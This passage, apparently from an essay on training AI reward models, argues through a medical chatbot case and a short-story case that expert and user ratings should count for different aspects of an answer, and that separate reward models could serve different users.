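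In the medical case from Buyl and colleagues, possible replies include a warning that the person may have depression, diabetes or a brain tumour, a gentle suggestion to see a doctor, and a promise that they are healthy and just need rest. A rater might put accuracy, referral to an expert, or keeping the patient calm first, and each priority can favour a different reply.

Physicians should reject the promise of good health, because nobody could know that from one message. Users might still approve of it after learning the results. Suppose 2% of people who send such a message have a serious illness. The other 98% will be fine, and may give the comforting reply a thumbs-up even months later. Their votes would outnumber those of the people it harmed by 49 to 1. This example supports expert judgement much better than the invoice does, because experts can take account of a rare but serious harm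 that a count of satisfied users would hide.

Dividing the question works for most of the medical answer. Physicians can judge which illnesses are plausible and how urgent a visit is, while patients can judge whether the explanation is clear and kind. Deciding whether to mention the brain tumour requires judgement from both. A physician can estimate how unlikely a tumour is, but patients differ in how much worry they would accept to hear about an unlikely danger. A chatbot could ask the person how much detail they want, since other people's votes can't determine that.

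The short story may contain no fault for an expert to detect, and no later result will prove a critic right. Aims are also hard to separate from means, since a story's voice is part of what the reader wants. The user's purpose can still determine whose taste counts. A parent who wants a bedtime story has little reason to follow a panel of critics, but a writer preparing a submission to a literary magazine may want that panel's opinion. A single reward model trained on both experts' and users' votes would serve at least one of these two people badly, whereas separate models would let each choose the relevant judges.
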